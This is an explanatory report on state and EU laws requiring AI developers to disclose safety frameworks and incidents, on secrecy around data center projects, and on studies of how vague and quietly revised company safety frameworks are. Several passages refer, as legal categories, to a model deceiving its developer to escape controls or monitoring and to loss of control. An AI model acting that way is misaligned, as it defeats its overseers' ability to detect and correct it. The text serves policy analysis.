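# Mandatory corporate disclosure of AI safety plans and local community impacts

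## What is a disclosure duty, and why propose one for AI companies?

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to the public, investors or a regulator. AI companies hold two kinds of information that outsiders often want but cannot get. People who use an AI model may want to know how its maker plans to keep its systems safe, including more powerful ones it has not yet built. People who live near a data center, a large building full of computers that run such models, may want to know how much electricity and water it uses, what its backup generators burn, how loud it is, and what the area gets back in jobs and tax revenue. Three US states have enacted a disclosure duty for the safety of the most powerful AI models. Duties to report local effects come from other laws, most of them older than the AI industry.

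Public information has large gaps on both AI safety and local impacts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that graded 14 major AI developers in 2024 on what they had made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures taken against them. Those grades predate the first state laws. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) stated in November 2026 that no source comprehensively measures data center energy use, according to *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026). The agency has proposed an annual survey of about 1,400 sites, but it would publish only aggregate results, so neighbors could not learn from them about a particular data center.

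Secrecy agreements widen the local gap. *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Hawkins, 2026) describes how nondisclosure agreements hid one company's negotiations with Louisiana officials from local residents, who were surprised by the result. *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) reports that dozens of elected officials in the state have signed such agreements. By the time residents hear of a project, officials may already have negotiated its tax breaks. Developers say they need confidentiality while they compare sites because rival towns are watching and some engineering plans contain trade secrets. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI promised in 2026 to stop using these agreements with local governments. The promises do not always cover partners and contractors, and an OpenAI project in Wisconsin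 is still subject to two agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. Ending the agreements also does not commit a company to publish anything itself.

### How disclosure differs from other rules

*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) uses the term "targeted transparency" for laws that compel companies or agencies to publish information, such as calorie counts on menus, in a standard format to reduce a specific risk. Freedom-of-information laws, by contrast, open existing records as an end in itself. Targeted transparency is common in American government. A survey in *An Unlikely Policy Innovation* found 133 federal rules of this type adopted between 1996 and 2005.

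A disclosure duty requires a company to describe what it has decided but leaves the decision to the company. A company that publishes a poor plan has therefore met a pure disclosure duty, although the plan may hurt its reputation. Under a licensing system, by contrast, a company may not operate until the government approves. OpenAI advocated licenses for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A technical standard prescribes what a product must do or how its maker must build it. Liability leaves the company free to act but makes it pay for harm afterwards.

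Weil and colleagues advise governments against relying on disclosure when no agreed measurements exist, when nobody can explain the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. They think a ban may be better where uneven responses would leave an unacceptable hazard in place, as with mercury in food. By these criteria, disclosure suits local effects such as electricity and water use, which can be metered in standard units, but it suits AI safety poorly. Bommasani and colleagues themselves point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and uneven responses could leave a risk of mass death in place.

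The main reply is that governments do not yet know enough to write anything stricter. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that policymakers cannot choose sensible aims for regulating the technology if they cannot see how developers design and use it. It gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address general-purpose models. On this view, disclosure is a step towards other rules. The argument is good, but it makes the duty's value depend on officials reading the reports and having the power to act on them.

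### How a published report could change what a company does

The most familiar way for disclosure to change a company's behavior is through the people who read it. Weil and colleagues describe an "action cycle" in which people see the information, understand it and change their choices, then the company notices and improves. Any of these steps can fail, and for AI, individual choice is a weak one. A customer can switch to another model, but as Bommasani and colleagues observe, individuals cannot opt out of the effects of widely deployed AI on society. Residents cannot switch to a different data center either. They act through votes, permit hearings and campaign groups, though Weil and colleagues warn that such groups may not share the aims of the people they claim to represent. Residents are clearly willing to act. In November 2026, at least 14 Ohio municipalities passed bans or restrictions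 on data centers, according to Saxena. But residents often don't get information early enough to bargain over a particular project.

A company may also change its behavior before anyone reads its disclosure. Weil and colleagues report that some chemical companies required to disclose toxic pollution reduced it before the public or press reacted. Managers who must publish a figure have to collect it first, and they may not like what they find. The same pressure can also distort priorities. For example, hospitals that must report some aspects of patient safety may neglect the rest. Bommasani and colleagues hope AI developers will compete on safety practices in a "race to the top", but they say this requires independent verification of the disclosures.

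The remaining route needs no public audience. A law can bind a company to a voluntary promise that it could otherwise abandon whenever it liked. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, does this. It applies most fully to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework, a standing document on how it assesses and reduces the gravest risks of its models. It must then comply with that framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, according to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 53* (2025).

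A disclosure duty lets a regulator hold a company to its own safety commitments without first settling which safety practices are best. But the company writes those commitments, so it has a reason to promise little or to use vague wording that few actions would clearly violate.

### Readers, and the facts they need

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* and concluded that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the consumers, investors, workers and residents who were supposed to use it. This is partly because these readers need different facts, so a disclosure law must include a test for what belongs in a report.

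Under financial materiality, the test that underlies US securities law, a company must report information that could influence investors' decisions. Under impact materiality, it must report information about significant effects on people or the environment, even if those effects never affect its accounts. The European Union's rules on corporate sustainability reporting apply both tests, an approach called double materiality.

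The financial test and the impact test can cover different facts about the same data center. If a company signs a fifteen-year contract for electricity, investors need to know because the payments may reduce profits for years. The contract therefore passes the financial test, even if nobody living nearby notices any difference. If the site runs its diesel generators on forty nights a year, the financial test would leave that out because the fuel bill is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The impact test would include it because residents breathe the exhaust and lose sleep. The impact test would also include the number of permanent jobs left when construction ends, which matters a great deal to workers in a small town even if it barely changes the company's global payroll.

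Safety information divides in the same way. A delayed model release can cost revenue, so investors will want to know about it. Researchers want test methods described in enough detail to repeat, though few people would trade shares based on that detail. A regulator wants to know if a model has deceived its own developer to escape monitoring, even if the episode cost nothing. SB 53 is based on impact, and covers catastrophic risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from listed kinds of misuse or loss of control. Legislators expressly excluded a fall in the value of shares from that damage.

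A disclosure duty can limit who receives the information. To protect commercial secrets and keep dangerous information from spreading, Kolt and colleagues would have companies share details of training runs only with governments, and safety test results and incident reports also with other developers and independent experts. Bommasani and colleagues lean more towards public disclosure, arguing that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm from a technology.

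Developers can cite investors' interests as a reason to withhold information from residents. They have defended confidential talks with local governments as a way to avoid "running afoul of insider trading rules", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Many talks between data center developers and local governments are wrapped in secrecy*. A plan for a large site might move a share price, but those rules concern people who trade on information that the market lacks, so a developer would avoid the problem by announcing its plan to everyone at once.

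### From voluntary promises to the first safety statutes

Safety disclosure began with promises from companies. In 2023, several leading developers told the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and the UK government asked companies for details of their safety practices and published them. Two early safety frameworks also appeared that year, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in December. An executive order from President Biden required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government, but it has since been rescinded.

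In May 2024, around an international summit in Seoul, leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS counts 20 signatories. The commitments call for companies to be transparent with the public about safety and to share more detail with trusted recipients, such as their home governments. Breaking the commitments carries no legal penalty.

California's legislature passed a much stronger bill that year, SB 1047, which combined disclosure with technical standards and liability. It would have required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, and outside audits. It would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and set penalties of up to 10% of the computing cost of training for a first offense. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most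 expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts for advice.

Bommasani and colleagues gave that advice in June 2025. Their case for disclosure draws on the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where companies had good internal research on the harm their products caused but told the public that the science was uncertain. AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone else. Because of the same history, the group said that transparency alone is not enough and recommended independent checks and whistleblower protections under the motto "trust but verify".

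SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. It protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents. But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that does require outside evaluation. CSIS sees a pattern in which the most demanding proposals failed and those that mirrored existing industry practice passed.

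### The older, separate line of local disclosure

Local reporting grew out of environmental and planning law. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. California and other states extended the idea to state or local approvals. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress required industrial facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals each year for a public register. Towns can also ask applicants for information through zoning and permit procedures.

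These duties attach to a project or a site, while safety duties attach to a company and its models. A developer with data centers in ten counties may answer to ten sets of officials, none of whom has any reason to ask about its safety framework. The newest federal measures also apply to projects or sites. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, requires certain large computing sites to pay the transmission costs assigned to them, as EconoTimes reports in *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). It also requires the EIA to include computing sites in its regular statistics, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

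California's safety law, SB 53, does not combine safety plans and local impacts in one report. The Assembly committee's 34-point summary of the law does not mention the power, water or noise of a developer's data centers. The experts whose advice shaped the law had excluded the environmental effects of data centers from their scope. CSIS compared nine American, European and voluntary frameworks and lists no local reporting among their shared elements, though it looked only at frontier AI policy, so a combined duty could exist in another statute. The European Union comes closest. Its definition of serious risk includes environmental harm, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy a model consumes. However, that figure is for a model, so residents could not use it to find out how much energy their local data center uses.

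## What must AI developers already publish about safety?

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All three states require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out the company's standing rules, and a transparency report for each new model. Developers must also report incidents and their own use of their models to state officials, but those reports are not public. The European Union's AI Act covers many of the same companies. It imposes some safety duties directly, and most of the resulting documents go to a regulator.

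### California's safety framework

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the part of SB 53 that contains the main publication duties. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework
2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
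3. applying mitigations, meaning measures that reduce the risks it finds
4. reviewing the risk assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) from theft or tampering
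8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

The second and third subjects matter most. A company might set its threshold at the point where a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model has crossed that threshold, readers would expect the framework to state what happens next, such as blocking certain questions or delaying the release. SB 53 doesn't set the threshold or the response. It also leaves the sixth subject to the company, so the company helps decide how often it must report.

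The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it can conclude that nothing needs to change. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need the state's approval, and the justification doesn't have to meet any test. The wording appears to let a company relax a rule in its framework, release a model under the relaxed rule and publish the change a few weeks later. Outsiders can still compare the published versions and read the company's reasons for each material change.

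### The report that comes with a new model

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with revenue below $500 million need to give only seven facts, none of which shows how dangerous the model is. These are the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

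Large frontier developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A company can meet the requirement on outside evaluators by saying it used none. Because the law requires only summaries, a company can leave out the details another laboratory would need to repeat its tests. It may publish this information in a system card or model card, the technical documents that many developers already release with their models.

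The transparency report requirement applies only to models that a company deploys. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the whole law, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. A company that keeps its strongest model in-house for a year, using it to write code and run experiments, does not have to publish a transparency report on that model during the year.

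### What goes only to the state

SB 53 partly fills that gap with confidential reports. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The company may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and residents cannot request them.

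Incident reports are exempt too. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
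- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds require harm to have happened already. Stealing a leading model's weights would not count as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt, even though the theft could give criminals a dangerous system. Only the fourth kind can give early warning, and the company has to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

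Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the legislature an annual report that anonymizes and combines information about the incidents it has reviewed. Until the first report appears, outsiders have no official count of the incidents companies have reported under the law.

### Redactions

SB 53 also lets a company redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as the purpose of the redaction allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

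Some of these exceptions are clearly reasonable. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help someone else do the same. The trade-secret exception is harder to judge, because a test result that embarrasses a company may also interest its competitors. Readers can see that something is missing and read the company's explanation, but they cannot check it. The five-year rule at least preserves the original for a later investigation.

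### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026, signed an amendment negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's. It changed the basis for defining a "large frontier developer" from computing power to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on July 6, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports.

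The three laws now share their main definitions, including the thresholds for computing power, revenue and catastrophic harm. Each law counts harm as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage come from a single incident. The laws also have the same four kinds of reportable incident, ten framework subjects and grounds for redaction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers will operate their models in all of them.

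The differences are mostly in timing and administration. The table is based on AGORA's copy of SB 53, the amended law in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the enrolled text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
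| What the framework describes | How the company "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the company "handles" each subject | How the company "approaches" each subject |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
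| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Annual incident summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting deadline starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which can be before the company is sure what happened. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for an internal investigation first. Early reports will often be incomplete, but all three states let companies amend them later.

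New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities doing academic research. The geographic limit probably makes little difference to a company that sells access to its models nationwide.

The main requirement New York and Illinois add for large developers is registration. A company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement, which gives its business names, addresses, major owners and contacts for officials. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more. The statement contains nothing about safety, but each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The lists help outsiders work out which companies must publish a framework. In California, outsiders would need to know how much computing power a company used in training, which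 they usually cannot observe. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, considering, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

New York's version could also become more demanding without another vote, because the new office can write rules and may consider requiring further reports or publications, such as information after an incident or copies of safety frameworks. A large developer in New York also needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, whereas in California the company sets the alternative schedule itself.

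Illinois requires companies to provide the four risk summaries in a machine-readable format so outsiders can more easily check claims about a model. It is also the only one of the three states to require an annual independent audit.

Law firms have described the Illinois dates differently. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections as the duties that begin in 2027, and puts the framework and audits in 2028. The enrolled text confirms those dates but sets no delayed start for transparency reports and 72-hour incident reports, which appear to begin when the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. For one year, a large developer's transparency report would have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. The developer could use the framework it already publishes for California.

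### The European route

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test. Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk in the state laws, as it includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. Article 55 of the act then requires it to:

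- evaluate the model, including through deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack

These are duties to do something about risk, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a company to explain what it has chosen to do.

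Article 55 is short, and the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

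That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Like the state laws, it requires a safety framework, but it specifies the contents in more detail. Signatories must address four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, they define tiers, usually by what a model can do, and explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable. They also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, a kind of forecast that no state law requires.

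A signatory gives the AI Office its full, unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it. It must normally also supply a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report must describe the model, the tests and their results, and the mitigations, and explain why the company concluded that the remaining risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. This is much more than the summaries California requires, and it would let an expert follow the company's reasoning.

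Signatories also send incident reports to the office, with deadlines that depend on the harm. They have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes the theft of model weights, so a theft that hurt nobody would be reportable in Europe, although it falls outside California's definition.

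The public sees far less, because the code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Act also requires every developer of a general-purpose model, including free and open-source models, to publish a summary of the content used for training. That summary is mainly useful to people with copyright or privacy concerns and contains little information about a model's dangers.

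So European officials may know much more about a model than Californian officials, even though the public could be entitled to less information in Europe than in California. The gap in public access is smaller in practice, because people anywhere can read a framework that a company puts on its website for California.

### Enforcement in late 2026

As of early December 2026, officials can enforce only California's law among the three state laws. California's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to follow its own framework. New York and Illinois cannot penalize anyone under their laws until January 2027.

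The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them for only a few months, since August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Developers of models that were already on the European market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### Describing your own rules and meeting someone else's

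A company could satisfy SB 53 while promising very little. Suppose a developer publishes a framework that treats a model as dangerous only if it can design, make and release a new biological weapon with no human help. A model could fall far short of that threshold and still help a trained person make a known weapon. The framework also says that the company will apply "proportionate" mitigations, that it may consult outside experts when managers think this useful, and that a senior executive will review test results before each release. Its commitments on the other subjects SB 53 requires it to cover are similarly weak.

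The company then releases a powerful model. In its transparency report, it states that the model did not cross the threshold and that no outside evaluators took part. If both statements are true, the company has described its approach, followed its own rules and not lied to the public.

California's attorney general might still object. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include "expert-level assistance" in creating a biological weapon, so a threshold that ignores such assistance may not meet the law's requirement on the second subject. New York's officials would have a somewhat better argument, because their law requires a description "in detail" and a few vague sentences hardly qualify. But neither state sets a minimum level of safety, so a slightly more careful version of the same document would be hard to challenge.

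A legal standard could instead forbid, for example, the release of any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons in an independent test. This company would then fail because of what its model did, regardless of what the company had written. Such a standard needs a test that regulators trust, and someone has to decide in advance how much help is too much. California's legislators avoided both problems by leaving these choices to companies.

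The European approach falls between the two. Developers choose their own tiers and decide how much risk they will accept, but the AI Act requires them to mitigate systemic risks, and the AI Office can conclude that a framework is too weak to do that. The code also expects signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, except when a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company cannot find suitable evaluators. Our hypothetical company could not simply report that it used none. How strict the approach is in practice depends on whether the AI Office is willing to tell a large company that its judgment about risk is wrong.

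### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a safety disclosure law for frontier developers. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Scott Franklin (R-FL) proposed on July 23, 2026. Lori Trahan (D-MA) is an original cosponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports, continuing risk assessments and independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size. These requirements make it closer to the Illinois law than to California's.

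Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the bill as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan had also worked on a draft that appeared in June and would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

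Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by September 17, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, but the White House may not be receptive.

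The article's title refers to an outline for federal legislation that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, meaning outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement
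- pacing the frontier, meaning control over how fast the most advanced AI develops

Only the first two elements resemble the existing state laws. Embedded evaluators would give outsiders far more information than a published report does, though the public would see it only if the evaluators could publish their findings. The last two elements would limit what companies may do. Amodei suggests, for instance, that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, a rule it could not meet by publishing a document.

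Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. His proposal is an outline from the head of one company, and no bill backs it yet. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

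## How reliable have published AI safety documents been?

A company's safety documents can be unreliable because they omit a subject, discuss it too vaguely to hold the company to its words, or make promises that the company later changes. Researchers have measured each of these problems, almost entirely from what companies publish. Their results therefore show how far outsiders can rely on the documents, but a company's private practice may be better or worse.

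### What companies leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they disclose about their main foundation model, a general-purpose model that other products build on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover how people use it and the effects of that use. Seven companies filled in a report. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, then let all 13 respond to their scores.

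The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues conclude from this spread that disclosure depends mainly on how much a company cares about it, since the market neither forces companies to disclose nor stops them. That conclusion may be a little hasty, because IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million and so probably had fewer commercial secrets to protect than companies at the frontier.

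Companies were much more open about their models' capabilities than about the risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. Five companies disclosed which outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Three published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies are more open about capabilities because good results help sell a product, while risk results may help someone sue.

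Environmental disclosure was worse. Ten companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of building their model, and only IBM and Writer gave figures for both energy and water. AI21 Labs published an energy figure in 2024 but not in 2025.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, when both the criteria and the list of companies changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents the drop as a decline in transparency, though it acknowledges the change in criteria. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. Four of the companies were new, and all four scored below average. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49.

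There is better evidence that companies have become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. All of these scores also predate SB 53.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

A safety framework can cover every subject and still commit the company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one in line with their pledge at the Seoul summit. It uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the people who make the decisions.

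A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all of it. The team published its reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each subject from any of the twelve would have scored 54%. Companies could gain most by copying in governance, where the best provisions together would score 75% against a median of 20%. They can model their risk committees and audit departments on those of banks and airlines. In risk analysis the best provisions would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well for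 AI.

Some gaps appeared in nearly every framework:

- Nine companies made no commitment to look for kinds of risk that they had not already identified, and the other three barely mentioned it.
- No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity.
- No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts to trick the model that may succeed.
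- Plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research that the company hoped to do. The median score was 6%.
- Seven companies wrote nothing that earned credit on internal audit, and eight had no senior executive in charge of risk.
- No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

Even where a framework covers a subject, vague wording can make its commitments unclear. Several companies set their danger threshold at "meaningful uplift", meaning real help to someone trying to cause harm, but don't define "meaningful". An outsider with the full test results still could not tell whether the model had crossed that threshold. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI to decide whether the risks meet that description and whether to act.

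Some companies also tied their standards to those of their rivals. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor built equally dangerous models without equivalent protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. That problem is real, but if several developers write such clauses, one company's lapse can lower the standard for all of them.

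The low scores should be read with care because Stelling and colleagues used a benchmark that they call aspirational, and a young industry was bound to do badly on it. They also scored whether a commitment was present and how firm it was, not whether it was good, so a company could set its danger threshold far too high and still score well. A high score also doesn't show that a company keeps its promises. They note that xAI released a model without the evaluation results that its framework had promised. The researchers' organization, SaferAI, had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Other scorecards, such as the AI Safety Index, use broader evidence and rank some of the companies differently.

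### How the promises change

Stelling and colleagues noticed that two companies had weakened their frameworks during the assessment. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed the company to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced a list of the evidence it would use to monitor released models with the general phrase "post-market monitoring".

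A reader can find such changes by comparing two long documents line by line, but most people will rely on the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much those accounts leave out.

Zhu collected 43 versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks, along with what each company had published about its revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, counting any statement from "we must" to "we may" as a commitment. Zhu classed a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a given result.

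Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn of each material change, and sorted the changes into three groups:

- **Announced:** the account identifies the change and its direction. Meta's changelog stated that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced:** the account names the subject but not what happened to it. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence".
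- **Silent:** the account does not identify the change at all. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. It reduced this to an option, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. It has a strict and a lenient version:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

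Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes 20 material changes, of which it announces 8, partly announces 6 and does not announce 6. The strict rate of unannounced changes includes the partly announced ones and is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. The lenient rate excludes them and is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%.

The real figures are close to those in this example. The company gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%.

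| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
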